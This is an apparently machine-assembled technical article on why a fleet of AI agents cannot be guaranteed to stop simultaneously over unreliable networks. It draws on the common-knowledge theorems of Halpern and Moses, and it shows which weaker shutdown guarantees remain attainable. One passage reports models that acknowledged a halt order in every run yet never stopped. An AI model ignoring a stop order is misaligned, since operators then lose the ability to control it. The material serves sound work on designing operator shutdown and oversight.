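# Limits on simultaneous shutdown and common knowledge in fleets of AI agents

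## What a stop order asks of a fleet, and how knowledge is defined

AI agents are programs in which an AI model works through a task by taking actions on its own, and companies now run large groups of them across many machines. An operator who wants to halt such a group, or change what its members may do, has to send the order over a network, which can deliver messages late or lose them. Computer scientists have studied what separate machines can do together under those conditions since the 1970s. Much of their work uses the concept of common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, trace the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who studied it in 1969 as a condition for social conventions. Halpern and Moses (1990),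 in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, applied it to networks of computers. They proved that a group can act at the same instant only with common knowledge that it is doing so, and that messages which may be late or lost cannot create that knowledge. An operator using such a network therefore cannot guarantee that every agent stops at once, but weaker guarantees are possible and are enough for many shutdowns.

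### An example fleet

A fleet is a set of agents that one operator runs on separate machines and that communicate only by messages. The example fleet from here on has 10,000 agents and one controller, the program that sends the operator's orders. A message that arrives takes between 10 and 50 milliseconds. In cases where messages can be lost, the network loses 1% of them. The clocks agree to within 50 milliseconds. An agent may be in the middle of an action, such as a payment or a file transfer, when the stop order arrives, and the longest such action takes 5 seconds.

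The figures are illustrative, but a fleet of this size has a precedent. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes 10,000 autonomous agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The agents sent 2.7 million messages on the problem, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

### Four requirements behind the word "shutdown"

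An agent has stopped when its last action has ended and it will start no other. A deadline stop requires every agent to have stopped by a stated time, whatever it knows about the others. If the network loses no messages and every agent obeys, the example fleet stops within 5.05 seconds of the controller sending the order, because delivery takes up to 50 milliseconds and the action under way takes up to 5 seconds to end. If the network loses 1% of messages, a single round of orders misses about 100 agents on average, and those agents keep running.

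The other requirements concern how the agents' stops relate to one another. An eventual joint stop requires that if any agent stops on the order, all of them eventually do. A joint stop within epsilon requires that if any agent stops on the order, all of them do so within a window of length epsilon. A simultaneous stop requires that if any agent stops on the order, all of them stop at the same instant. Fagin and colleagues define the same three relations for events in general and call them eventual coordination, epsilon-coordination and perfect coordination.

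In the fleet without loss, an idle agent can stop after 10 milliseconds, while a busy one may take 5.05 seconds, so the shortest window the operator can promise is 5.04 seconds. If agents may abandon an action halfway, the window shrinks to 40 milliseconds, which is the spread in delivery times, but some actions may be left unfinished.

A simultaneous stop is also a joint stop within any epsilon, and a joint stop within epsilon is also an eventual joint stop. The simultaneous stop is therefore the strictest of the three, but it is not necessarily the safest to require. All three apply only if some agent stops, so a fleet in which no agent ever stops satisfies them all, and only the deadline stop requires any agent to halt.

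Whether agents need to stop together depends on their work. Suppose one agent debits accounts, another credits them, and both go through the same list of transfers at 25 a second. If the debiting agent halts while the crediting agent runs on, the bank pays out money it has taken from nobody. A gap of 40 milliseconds leaves one unmatched credit. If the network lost the crediting agent's stop order, the gap has no limit, and unmatched credits build up at 1,500 a minute. Similar harm arises when a monitoring agent halts before the agent whose work it checks.

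Halpern and Moses describe a milder case in distributed databases, whose sites record a transaction at slightly different times. The sites' records disagree during this "window of vulnerability" and agree again once the last site has recorded the transaction. A stopped fleet has no such built-in repair, so the unmatched credits stay on the books until somebody reverses them.

Many fleets have no such links between their members. If 10,000 agents each search for a proof along a separate line and 9,900 of them halt, the remaining 100 waste some computing time but do no other damage. If the operator orders the stop because each agent is doing harm by itself, such as breaking into other companies' systems, each agent that halts reduces the harm. Making some agents wait until all of them can halt together would prolong the harm, so a deadline stop is the right demand in that case.

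Some of the harm from a halt would occur even if every agent stopped at the same moment. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023) gives the example of an agent that has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting when its user turns it off, leaving the two guests misinformed. The paper suggests preparing a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the invited guests that the agent has terminated. It also distinguishes ending an agent from halting one category of its actions, for instance by revoking its financial credentials, and says the user's power to stop an agent should extend to any sub-agents it has started. It acknowledges that a shutdown may sometimes do more harm than good, as when a faulty agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

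### Runs, histories and what an agent knows

To determine which of these requirements a fleet can meet, we need to specify exactly what information each agent has when it acts. Halpern and Moses define a system as the set of all runs that its design and network permit. A run is one complete possible execution, including every message, its arrival time if it arrives, and every clock reading. A point is a run together with a time.

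An agent's local history at a point is everything it has observed so far: its starting state, the messages it has sent and received, and its clock readings. Its actions can depend on nothing else, so a protocol is a rule that assigns an action to each local history. An agent with the same history at two points does the same thing at both. An agent's random draws count as part of its history, so this also holds for language models, which choose their words partly at random.

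Agent i knows a fact f at a point, written Kᵢ f, if f holds at every point where i has the same local history. These points include the actual one, so an agent can know only what is true.

An agent's knowledge depends on which runs are possible as well as on the run that occurs. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) shows this with a single message. In the fleet, suppose the controller sends agent 1 the stop order and it arrives 20 milliseconds later. If the network never loses messages, the controller knows after 50 milliseconds that agent 1 has the order, because the order has arrived in every possible run with the same controller history. If the network loses 1% of messages, the controller doesn't know this in the same run, because its history so far would be identical if the network had dropped the order. A 99% probability of arrival is not enough, because the controller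 knows the order has arrived only if it has arrived in every possible run with that history.

### From one agent's knowledge to common knowledge

For a group of agents, E f means that everyone in the group knows f. Repetition gives the higher levels: E² f means that everyone knows that everyone knows f, and in general Eᵏ⁺¹ f is E(Eᵏ f). Common knowledge, C f, is the infinite conjunction

C f = E f and E² f and E³ f and so on.

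The weakest form of group knowledge is distributed knowledge, D f, which is what someone could work out from all the members' histories combined. Formally, D f holds when f is true at every point where all the members have the same histories as now. For example, when the last agent halts, the combined histories show that every agent has stopped, because each agent's history contains its own halt. Yet there may be no single member who knows this, and the controller has to collect 10,000 reports before it does.

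Halpern and Moses use an old puzzle to show that the number of levels of knowledge a group has reached can matter. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that somebody is muddy. But Alice can't rule out that she is clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she does not know that Bob knows. Their father now announces in front of both that at least one of them is muddy, and repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice infers from Bob's "no" that he sees mud, which must be hers. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both say yes. If the father had told each child privately instead, they would have learned nothing useful. A controller that sends 10,000 separate messages is in the same position as a father who tells each child privately.

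The infinite conjunction is exact, but it gives an odd picture of how common knowledge comes about. The children do not learn infinitely many facts one after another. The announcement puts them in a state in which each knows that somebody is muddy and also knows that they are all in this state. As an equation, with X for the state:

X = E(f and X)

A solution is a set of points, and there can be several. The empty set is always one, since nobody can know a contradiction. Common knowledge of f is the greatest solution, the one that contains all the others, and two steps show that this agrees with the conjunction:

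- C f solves the equation. To know a list of facts is to know each of them, so E(f and C f) comes to E f and E² f and E³ f and so on, which is C f again.
- Every solution lies inside C f. If X is a solution, then wherever X holds everyone knows f, so X implies E f. Everyone also knows X, and X implies E f, so everyone knows E f, which is E² f. The same step repeated gives every higher level.

Halpern and Moses also use the equation to define attainable substitutes for common knowledge by replacing E with weaker operators.

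The points can also be pictured as a web, with a link between two points whenever some member of the group has the same history at both. Then E f holds at a point if f holds everywhere within one link of it, Eᵏ f holds if f holds everywhere within k links, and C f holds if f holds at every point that a chain of any length can reach. So if even one chain leads to a point where the controller never sent the order, the group lacks common knowledge that the controller sent it.

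### What one acknowledged message adds

In this example, the group is just the controller and agent 1, communicating over the network that loses 1% of messages, and f is the fact that the controller has issued the stop order. Each message that arrives raises the pair's knowledge of f by one level.

| Latest message to arrive | What its receiver now knows | Level the pair has reached |
|---|---|---|
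| None | (Only the controller knows f) | None |
| Stop order, to agent 1 | f | E f |
| Acknowledgement, to the controller | Agent 1 knows f | E² f |
| Receipt for the acknowledgement, to agent 1 | The controller knows that agent 1 knows f | E³ f |

After the order arrives, agent 1 knows f and knows that the controller knows it, but the controller does not yet know whether the order arrived. The controller learns this from the acknowledgement, but agent 1 cannot tell whether the acknowledgement got through. Once agent 1 gets the receipt, it knows that the acknowledgement arrived, but the controller does not know whether the receipt did. Whoever sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so a finite exchange produces only a finite level of nested knowledge.

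Each level takes far more messages for the full fleet. The first takes 10,000 delivered orders. If all traffic passes through the controller, the second takes 10,000 acknowledgements and then 10,000 notices that every acknowledgement has arrived, and each further level takes another 20,000 messages. At that rate, the 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged would have been enough for about 135 levels.

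### Information, computation and obedience

Under these definitions, the designer or an auditor ascribes knowledge to an agent from outside, by comparing histories across possible runs. The agent doesn't need to think about what it knows. Moses applies the definition even to a bedside lamp's switch, which computes nothing. A switch in the off position "knows" that the lamp is dark because the lamp is dark in every possible run with the switch in that position.

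This definition is useful for questions about shutdown because limits stated in its terms apply to a very capable model as much as to a ten-line script. If an agent's complete local history lacks the information an action requires, no amount of intelligence can derive it from that history.

The definition counts an agent as knowing any information it has, even if it fails to use or obey that information. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) placed a halt order in the prompts of two older OpenAI models, which acknowledged the order in all 20 runs but stopped in none. Operators can avoid relying on obedience by using an enforcement point, which is a component outside the agent, such as its host machine, that can cut the agent off. The same analysis then applies to the host, because it also acts only on its own history.

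Moses links knowledge to action by proving that if a fact is a necessary condition for an action, and the agent's history determines whether it acts, then the agent must know the fact when it acts. If the agent did not know the fact, the fact would be false at some other point where the agent has the same history, and the agent would act there too, violating the condition. For example, a cash machine that may pay only customers with money in their accounts must turn away even a rich customer when its line to the bank is down, because it cannot check the balance.

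Under a deadline stop, an agent's halt doesn't depend on what the other agents do, so it needs only the order or its own clock. Under a simultaneous stop, each agent may halt only if all the others are halting at that moment. It must therefore know that they are halting when it halts, and since the same holds for the others, it must also know that they know all the agents are halting.

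## Why a simultaneous stop needs common knowledge that messages cannot create

In a simultaneous stop, whether each agent halts depends on what the others know, which it can learn only through messages. Computer scientists study this difficulty through the coordinated attack problem, also called the two generals' problem. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published an early version about two groups of gangsters in 1975, and the database researcher Jim Gray recast it with generals in 1978.

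Two divisions of an army are camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. They will win if they attack simultaneously, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general initially plans to attack. General A wants to attack at dawn, but can reach general B only by a messenger, who takes an hour and may get lost or be captured. In Halpern and Moses's version, every messenger happens to get through that night, and the question is how long the generals need to agree on the attack.

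They never manage to attack together. A will not attack without an acknowledgement from B, and B will not attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived. As with the controller and agent 1, each further message leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived.

The debiting and crediting agents from the payment example face the same problem. Suppose the operator types the stop order into the debiting agent's machine, and that agent has to arrange the stop with the crediting agent over the network that loses 1% of messages. Suppose also that their clocks agree perfectly, so the network is the only obstacle. Both agents must stop at the same instant or not at all. Each acts only on its own history, and if no message arrives, both keep running.

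### Removing the last message

In a hypothetical three-message protocol, the debiting agent sends the order "stop at noon", the crediting agent acknowledges it, and the debiting agent sends a receipt for the acknowledgement. The two agents stop at noon if all three messages have arrived.

The debiting agent receives no messages after sending the receipt, so at noon it has the same history whether the receipt arrived or the network dropped it. It therefore stops in both cases. Since neither agent may stop alone, the crediting agent must also stop in both cases, so the pair did not need the receipt.

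In the run without the receipt, the acknowledgement is the last message to arrive. If the network had dropped it, the crediting agent, which sent it, would have the same history at noon and would still stop. The debiting agent must then stop too, without having received an acknowledgement. In that run, only the order arrives. The debiting agent sent the order and cannot tell whether it arrived, so it stops at noon even if the network dropped the order. The crediting agent must then stop at noon without having received anything, although the agents were supposed to keep running if no message arrived.

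Halpern and Moses argue the general case by induction on the number of messages that arrive before the stop. With no messages, the agents do not stop. Suppose they never stop after k messages but do stop after k + 1 in some run. The sender of the last message has the same history if the network drops that message and any later ones, so it stops at the same instant. The other agent must stop with it. The two have then stopped after only k messages, which contradicts the assumption.

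Any handshake must therefore break one of the conditions. Suppose the debiting agent stops at noon if it has the acknowledgement, and the crediting agent stops at noon if it has the receipt. Then the debiting agent stops alone whenever the network delivers the first two messages and drops the third, which happens in 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1%, of attempts. If the agents add a fourth message, losing that message causes the same problem.

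Yemini and Cohen published a detailed proof in 1979 that also compared different scenarios. They complained that such proofs were cumbersome without formal tools for reasoning about protocols. Halpern and Moses used their definition of knowledge as such a tool. They split the result into two parts, one about what a simultaneous action requires and one about what a network can provide.

### A simultaneous stop implies common knowledge

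Let s be the fact that all agents in the group are stopping at this instant. Under any protocol that guarantees a simultaneous stop, s is common knowledge whenever the agents stop. Halpern and Moses state this result for two generals (Proposition 4), but the two-step proof works for a group of any size.

1. *If s holds, everyone knows s.* The protocol guarantees that no agent stops unless all do, so s is a necessary condition for each agent's stop. As Moses proved, an agent must know such a condition when it acts, so E s holds.
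2. *If s holds, s is common knowledge.* Step 1 applies at every point, so everyone who knows s also knows E s. The same step repeated gives every higher level, and together these are C s.

In the web of points, no link leads from a point where the agents are stopping together to one where they are not.

The proof makes no assumptions about the network. It applies even to agents with perfect clocks and unlimited computing power, and to any other action a group must take at the same instant. It also shows that no finite number of acknowledgements is enough for the generals, because they need every level of knowledge and each delivered message adds at most one level.

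### Common knowledge must reach all agents at once

The second part of the argument starts from a property of common knowledge itself. Lemma 2 of Halpern and Moses is that for any group and any fact f, these three statements are equivalent:

- f is common knowledge.
- Every member knows that f holds and that f is common knowledge.
- At least one member knows that f holds and that f is common knowledge.

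The first statement implies the second by the equation C f = E(f and C f), and the second immediately implies the third. The third implies the first because an agent can know only what is true, so if even one member knows that f is common knowledge, then it is.

No member can learn that f is common knowledge before the others do. Suppose time passes in steps, and f becomes common knowledge at step 4. Then every member's history must have changed between steps 3 and 4. If one member's history had not changed, that member would already have known at step 3 that f was common knowledge, so f would have been common knowledge then.

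The arrival of a message changes only the receiver's history. If the stop order reaches one agent after 12 milliseconds and another after 31, neither arrival can make the order common knowledge by itself. Each tick of a shared clock changes every agent's history at the same instant, which is why a shared clock can sometimes create common knowledge.

Lemma 2 implies that if some member of the group has the same history at two points, then f is common knowledge at both points or at neither. Halpern and Moses list this result as Lemma 3, and the proofs below use it.

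### Messages that may be lost or delayed without limit

Halpern and Moses say that communication is not guaranteed if the network meets two conditions:

- At any time, it is possible that no message will arrive from then on.
- If an agent receives nothing for a while, then for all it knows, nobody else has received anything during that time either.

The second condition applies when an agent i receives no messages between times t′ and t in a run r. There must then be another possible run that matches r up to t′ and has the same starting states and clock readings. In that run, i has the same history up to t, but no other agent receives a message from t′ until t.

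Theorem 5 compares an arbitrary run r with a silent run, which has the same starting states and clock readings as r but in which no message arrives before time t. For a group of at least two agents, the theorem states that

f is common knowledge at time t in r if and only if f is common knowledge at time t in the silent run.

The proof is again an induction, on the number of messages that arrive in r before t.

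- *No messages arrive.* Then each agent has the same starting state, the same clock readings and the same (empty) list of received messages in both runs, so it has also sent the same messages. Its history is the same in both, and Lemma 3 gives the result.
- *k + 1 messages arrive, and the theorem holds for runs with k or fewer.* Let t′ be the time of the last arrival, and let j be an agent that receives a message then. Pick a member i of the group other than j. Agent i receives nothing between t′ and t, so by the second condition there is a run r′ in which i has the same history at t, but j's last message never arrives. At most k messages arrive in r′, so f is common knowledge in r′ exactly if it is in the silent run. By Lemma 3, applied to agent i, f is common knowledge in r exactly if it is in r′.

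Each removed message adds one link to the chain of points, and the comparison with the silent run adds one more. If the network that carried the 2.7 million messages of OpenAI's mathematics agents met the two conditions, a chain of at most 2,700,001 links would connect the end of that exchange to a point where no agent had received anything. A chain that long prevents common knowledge just as a chain of two links does.

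Halpern and Moses's conclusion about coordinated attack, Corollary 6, follows from Theorem 5 and Proposition 4. In the silent run no agent stops, so s is false there and cannot be common knowledge. By Theorem 5, s is then not common knowledge at any time in any other run, so by Proposition 4 the agents never stop. If an operator requires a protocol that guarantees a simultaneous stop over such a network, no agent will ever stop on the order, even when the network delivers every message.

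No finite level of knowledge is enough to guarantee a simultaneous stop, although a finite level was enough for the muddy children. Two agents can reach level 100 or level 1,000 if enough messages arrive, but the proof still rules out a guaranteed simultaneous stop. If the network may lose every message, a variant of the argument rules out even an eventual joint stop, where the agents need not stop at the same time.

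In practice, programs handle loss by resending a message until the receiver acknowledges it. Even if this guarantees that every order eventually arrives, the delay has no upper limit. If the controller sends a copy every 100 milliseconds and the network independently drops each copy with a probability of 1%, the chance that it drops the first five is one in 10 billion, but it could still drop the first five, or even the first fifty.

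Theorem 7 extends the result to networks of this kind, where every message arrives but may take arbitrarily long. The same proof works because it uses only the second condition. An agent that has heard nothing by noon cannot rule out that nobody else has heard anything either, and its history at noon is the same whether the missing messages will arrive at one o'clock or never.

### When every message arrives on time

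Neither theorem applies to the lossless version of the example fleet, because its messages always arrive within 50 milliseconds. Common knowledge is still impossible, and Halpern and Moses show why with an example of two processors called R2 and D2.

A message from R2 to D2 arrives either immediately or after exactly ε seconds, and both processors have common knowledge of this. The message doesn't include the time R2 sent it. Suppose ε is 40 milliseconds, the spread in the fleet's delivery times, and R2 sends a stop order at time 0.

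- D2 knows about the order when it arrives, which is after 40 milliseconds at the latest.
- R2 does not know how long the order took. It must wait until 40 milliseconds have passed before it knows that D2 has the order.
- D2 does not know how long the order took either. For all D2 knows, R2 sent it at the very moment it arrived, so D2 must wait another 40 milliseconds after the arrival to know that R2 knows that D2 has it.
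- R2 has to allow for an arrival at 40 milliseconds, which would keep D2 waiting until 80. So only at 80 milliseconds does R2 know that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 has the order.

By induction, if "R2 knows that D2 knows that" is repeated k times in front of "R2 has sent the order", the resulting statement first becomes true after kε seconds.

| Time since R2 sent the order | Repetitions of "R2 knows that D2 knows" |
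|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 1 |
| 80 milliseconds | 2 |
| 1 second | 25 |
| 1 minute | 1,500 |
| 1 hour | 90,000 |

Common knowledge would take infinitely many repetitions, so the two never reach it, even though D2 received the order within the first 40 milliseconds. In the fleet, where delivery also takes at least 10 milliseconds, each level of knowledge comes 10 milliseconds later, but the intervals between levels stay the same.

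The web of points makes it easier to see what goes wrong. Suppose the order took 40 milliseconds, and look at the situation at 100 milliseconds:

1. D2 received the order at 40. It cannot rule out that R2 sent it at 40 and it arrived at once.
2. If R2 had sent it at 40, R2 could not rule out that it arrived at 80.
3. If it had arrived at 80, D2 could not rule out that R2 sent it at 80.
4. If R2 had sent it at 80, R2 could not rule out that it would arrive only at 120.
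5. If it were due to arrive at 120, D2 would have received nothing yet, and could not rule out that R2 was going to send it at 120.

A chain of five links leads from a point where D2 has had the order for 60 milliseconds to a point where R2 has not sent it. Waiting another 40 milliseconds adds two links, but however long the two agents wait, a chain still connects such points. The argument holds even if R2 and D2 have perfectly synchronised clocks, because D2's clock shows when the order arrived, not when R2 sent it.

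### Small errors in timing

Theorem 8 applies to systems with what Halpern and Moses call temporal imprecision, where one agent's entire history could have happened slightly later without any agent, including that one, noticing a difference. Almost all real systems have this property, including those in which messages carry timestamps.

Messages cannot create common knowledge if there is some uncertainty about when each machine starts and how long each message takes, as is ordinary in a network. Suppose agent 1 had started a microsecond later, with its clock readings shifted by the same microsecond, and every message to it had taken a microsecond longer and every message from it a microsecond less. A message that took 30 milliseconds would then have taken 30.001 or 29.999, which is well within the fleet's normal range of delays. Every agent, including agent 1, would have seen the same messages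 at the same readings of its own clock.

By the theorem, a group of two or more agents in a system with temporal imprecision can neither gain nor lose common knowledge of a fact during a run. Let r be the actual run and r′ the shifted run. At time t, all agents except agent 1 have the same history in r and r′, so a link leads from r to r′. Agent 1's history at time t in r′ is the one it had in r a microsecond earlier, so a second link leads back to r at that earlier time. Each such pair of links moves back one microsecond, so about 10 million links lead from 5.05 seconds after the start of a run to time 0. By Lemma 3, common knowledge is the same at both ends.

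Halpern and Moses point out that, strictly speaking, even people cannot acquire common knowledge of a new fact. The muddy children don't all take in their father's words at exactly the same moment, so the puzzle works only if we ignore the differences in timing.

In many fleets we can ignore it too. Theorem 8 rules out perfect simultaneity however small the imprecision is, but it sets no minimum gap between the agents' stops. If the debiting and crediting agents process 25 transfers a second and stop a microsecond apart, the gap splits a transfer in about one stop out of 40,000. A lost stop order is much more dangerous because it leaves one agent running until someone intervenes. So the theorems about lost and unboundedly late messages matter more to an operator than Theorem 8, even though fewer systems meet their conditions.

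### Cases the theorems leave open

Whether a group can guarantee that an order will stop all its agents simultaneously depends on its network and its clocks. The table assumes that agents keep running if they receive no message, and that machines without a perfect shared clock have slightly uncertain starting times.

| Network | Clocks | Simultaneous stop on an order |
|---|---|---|
| May lose any message | Perfect and shared | Impossible |
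| Delivers every message, with no limit on the delay | Perfect and shared | Impossible |
| Delivers every message in 10 to 50 milliseconds | Agree to within 50 milliseconds | Impossible |
| Delivers every message in 10 to 50 milliseconds | Perfect and shared | Possible |
| Delivers every message in exactly 30 milliseconds | None needed | Possible |

Halpern and Moses note that with a perfect shared clock, it becomes common knowledge at 5 o'clock that it is 5 o'clock. If the controller writes the sending time into a stop order, the order becomes common knowledge 50 milliseconds after that time, because all the agents know that everyone has it by then. Idle agents can stop at that instant. If some agents may be busy, they can all agree to stop 5.05 seconds after the sending time, when the longest action will have ended. An order that names a future stopping time also works, provided the protocol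 requires the controller to send it at least 50 milliseconds ahead.

Agents don't need a shared clock if the delay is exact. If an order always takes exactly 30 milliseconds to reach every agent, they can stop when it arrives, because each knows that the others are receiving it at that moment. With a delay of exactly an hour, the agents could still stop together, because the order would become common knowledge an hour after the controller sent it. R2 and D2 fail to reach common knowledge because they are uncertain about the delay, and they would still fail if the uncertainty were only a nanosecond.

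Facts that hold in every possible run are common knowledge from the beginning, without any messages. They include the protocol itself, the limits on delivery times, and any rule that the operator installs in every agent before the fleet starts. Halpern and Moses compare such facts to the meaning of a red traffic light among licensed drivers. Theorem 5 allows this common knowledge because the group would also have it in a silent run. So if every agent has a perfect clock and a built-in, unconditional rule to stop at 17:00, the fleet can stop simultaneously even if the network loses every message. But the operator has to choose the time before the fleet starts, so this doesn't help in an emergency.

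### What agents do when no message arrives

Corollary 6 assumes that agents keep running when they receive no messages. The matching assumption in the story of the generals is easy to miss, because it seems obvious that an army with no plans to attack stays in its camp. For a fleet of agents, it is a design decision. The assumption fails if agents halt when they lose contact with their controller instead of working through the network failure.

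Reversing the default still does not let the operator control a simultaneous stop with messages. Suppose the agents have perfect clocks and stop at 17:00 unless they receive a message telling them to carry on, and that this protocol guarantees they never stop separately. In the run where no messages arrive, they all stop at 17:00, and by Proposition 4 this is common knowledge. By Theorem 5, it is then also common knowledge at 17:00 in every run with the same starting states and clock readings. Since common knowledge is always true, the agents stop at 17:00 in all those runs, even when every message to carry on arrived.

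Over a network that may lose any message, messages can neither trigger nor cancel a guaranteed simultaneous stop. Only the agents' starting states and clocks can determine when it happens. If the stop depends on messages, then in some runs a message to carry on reaches one agent but not another, and one of them stops alone.

In many shutdowns, it is acceptable for agents to stop at different times. A permission to run that expires unless the operator renews it does not guarantee a simultaneous stop, but it can halt an agent that no stop order reaches.

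### A second derivation, from irrevocable choices

*On the Complexity of Determinations* (Hellerstein, 2026) derives a related impossibility from a theory about choices that cannot be undone, where a system has to commit to one of several acceptable outcomes. The theory's central measure is determination depth, the smallest number of successive layers into which the commitments can be grouped so that those within a layer can be made in any order. For example, a server choosing one of several proposals first closes the list and then draws a winner. The draw depends on which proposals are on the list, so the depth is two.

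The impossibility theorem is about a commitment by one agent that is valid only after a commitment by another. In the payment example, the crediting agent may halt for good only after the debiting agent has closed its list of transfers, because otherwise it would leave later debits unmatched. Hellerstein assumes that for any event at one agent, some possible history without that event looks the same to the other agent. A crediting agent that halts after the list has closed would then also halt in a history where the list is still open, so no strategy can guarantee a valid result.

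Like Halpern and Moses, Hellerstein compares two histories that one agent cannot tell apart. But the proof doesn't need infinitely many levels of knowledge, and it concerns actions that must happen in a certain order, whereas the coordinated attack concerns actions at the same instant. Hellerstein also counts the synchronization points this ordering requires, which are moments when all agents see the same set of outcomes still open to them. If every layer has to wait for a commitment at a different agent, the number of synchronization points a task needs equals its determination depth. Suppose the debiting agent closes its list, the crediting agent then works through what remains and halts, and a monitoring agent then checks the accounts and halts. This shutdown has three layers and would need three synchronization points.

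The same measure can be used to count the layers that a design avoids by assuming common knowledge. Many models of parallel computing assume that every machine knows the full list of participants, and Hellerstein calculates that this assumption removes one layer. A fleet whose agents can start further agents has no fixed list, so it may need that extra layer to establish who is taking part before it can shut down in stages.

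Hellerstein's assumption about what agents can distinguish is too strong for ordinary networks. Taken literally, it means that an agent cannot tell whether anything has happened at another agent, even the sending of a message it has already received. But when the crediting agent receives the message "list closed", it knows that the debiting agent sent it. If the debiting agent sends this message only after closing the list, the crediting agent can then safely halt, however long the message took. As worded, the theorem applies only to agents that can never learn anything from one another. Halpern and Moses allow agents to learn from every message they receive and still rule out common knowledge, so their result does limit real fleets.

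Hellerstein assumes that the conditions for a synchronization point are already common knowledge, so counting these points cannot show how a fleet would create one over an unreliable network. A staged shutdown can often do without them, because the agents in each stage need to know only that the previous stage has finished. On the fleet's lossless network, the three-stage shutdown takes two messages in sequence, one at each handover, which add 20 to 100 milliseconds to the time the agents spend on their work.

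## What can be guaranteed instead: eventual, bounded-time and timestamped common knowledge

Machines in different places often act together, for example when two banks settle a payment, even though their messages cannot create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses explain that this is possible because most joint tasks don't require the machines to act at exactly the same instant, and because a machine can sometimes act safely as if it had common knowledge when it doesn't.

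If agents don't have to act at the same time, states of knowledge weaker than common knowledge are enough. Common knowledge of f is the greatest solution of X = E(f and X), where E(p) means that everyone in the group knows p now. Halpern and Moses replace E with operators that let the members of the group learn f at different times.

| State of knowledge | Equation | When each member knows "f and X" | Matching stop |
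|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-common knowledge | X = Eᵋ(f and X) | At some moment in a window of length epsilon that includes the present | Joint stop within epsilon |
| Eventual common knowledge | X = E◇(f and X) | At some time in the run | Eventual joint stop |
| Timestamped common knowledge | X = Eᵀ(f and X) | When the member's own clock reads T | Stop at T on each agent's clock |

Common knowledge implies epsilon-common knowledge for every epsilon, and epsilon-common knowledge implies eventual common knowledge.

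### Stopping on receipt

Suppose the controller sends the stop order to all 10,000 agents at the same time over the lossless network, and each agent stops when its copy arrives. Idle agents then all stop within 40 milliseconds of one another, because delivery times differ by at most that much.

Let f be the fact that at least one agent has received the order. Whenever f holds, there is a 40-millisecond window around the present in which every agent knows f at some moment, so f implies Eᵋ f. By Halpern and Moses's induction rule, any fact that implies Eᵋ of itself also implies epsilon-common knowledge of itself. The fleet therefore has epsilon-common knowledge of the order as soon as the first copy arrives, after at most 10,000 messages and no acknowledgements.

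Fagin and colleagues prove the converse. Under any protocol that guarantees a joint stop within epsilon, the agents have epsilon-common knowledge of the stop whenever one of them stops. So if a network cannot provide this knowledge, no protocol can guarantee such a stop on it.

The 40-millisecond window depends on the controller sending all the copies at once. If it takes 200 milliseconds to send 10,000 copies one after another, the window grows to 240 milliseconds.

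When the sender also has to stop, it can narrow the gap by waiting after it sends the order. Suppose the operator types the order into the debiting agent's machine, and that agent passes it on to the crediting agent. If the debiting agent stops as soon as it sends the message, the crediting agent stops 10 to 50 milliseconds later. If the debiting agent waits 30 milliseconds after sending, the two stop at most 20 milliseconds apart. Halpern and Moses make the same point about their processors R2 and D2, which can halve epsilon if R2 waits for half of epsilon.

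Unlike ordinary knowledge, epsilon-common knowledge of a fact does not require the fact to be true at the moment. For example, within one 40-millisecond window around noon, everyone in a group with good clocks can know first that noon has not come and then that it has. This is not a problem for facts that stay true once they are true, such as "the controller has sent the order", but it can be a problem for "the order is in force" if the controller may withdraw it.

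### Stopping eventually

If the network delivers every message but sets no limit on the delay, agents that stop on receipt will still all stop eventually. The order becomes eventual common knowledge, because each agent that receives it knows that every other agent has received it or will, and that each of them will know the same.

This guarantee may be of little use for agents whose work is linked. Suppose the controller resends the order until each agent acknowledges it, and the crediting agent's connection fails for ten minutes. The crediting agent eventually stops, but by then, at 25 transfers a second, it has made 15,000 unmatched credits.

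### Stopping at a set clock time

The controller can write a stopping time T into the order, so that the agents stop at T rather than on receipt. The order has to reach every agent by the time that agent's clock reads T. Delivery takes up to 50 milliseconds, and an agent's clock may be up to 50 milliseconds ahead of the controller's, so the controller sends the order when its own clock reads T minus 100 milliseconds. The order is then timestamped common knowledge, because each agent knows of it when its own clock reads T, knows that the others know of it when their clocks read T, and so on.

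If idle agents stop at T, they stop within 50 milliseconds of one another, because their clocks may differ by that much. If they stop on receipt, the spread is 40 milliseconds, but it depends on when the copies are delivered. A set time removes that dependence. If the controller needs 200 milliseconds to send all the copies, it can start 300 milliseconds before T and the spread stays at 50 milliseconds, whereas stopping on receipt would increase it to 240.

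Busy agents gain more because, when they stop on receipt, their stops can be 5.04 seconds apart, as some have to finish a long action first. If the controller sends the order 5.1 seconds before T, every action under way ends by T, and agents that finish early can fill the remaining time with shorter actions. But the fleet keeps working for those 5.1 seconds, which is the wrong choice if the agents are doing harm.

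Theorem 12 of Halpern and Moses relates timestamped common knowledge to the other kinds:

- If all clocks always show the same time, then at T it is the same as common knowledge.
- If all clocks are within epsilon of one another, then at T on any agent's clock it implies epsilon-common knowledge.
- If every clock reads T at some time, it implies eventual common knowledge.

Even the condition in the last case can fail. If software corrects a slow clock by moving it from two seconds before T to one second after, the clock never reads T, and an agent waiting for exactly T keeps running. Agents should therefore stop at the first reading of T or later.

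Halpern and Moses point out that many protocols work in numbered phases, and that the phase number can serve as the clock reading, so T doesn't have to be a time of day. The debiting and crediting agents could use their position in the list of transfers. Suppose they are never more than two transfers apart, and the debiting agent is on transfer 1,000 when it sends the order. The crediting agent is then on transfer 1,002 at most, and can complete no more than two transfers in the 50 milliseconds the message may take. If the order is to stop after transfer 1,010, it arrives in time, and both agents stop at the same place in the list. They leave no unmatched credits, even though they stop at different moments. For the bank, this is better than a simultaneous stop, which could leave the agents two transfers apart.

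### What lost and late messages rule out

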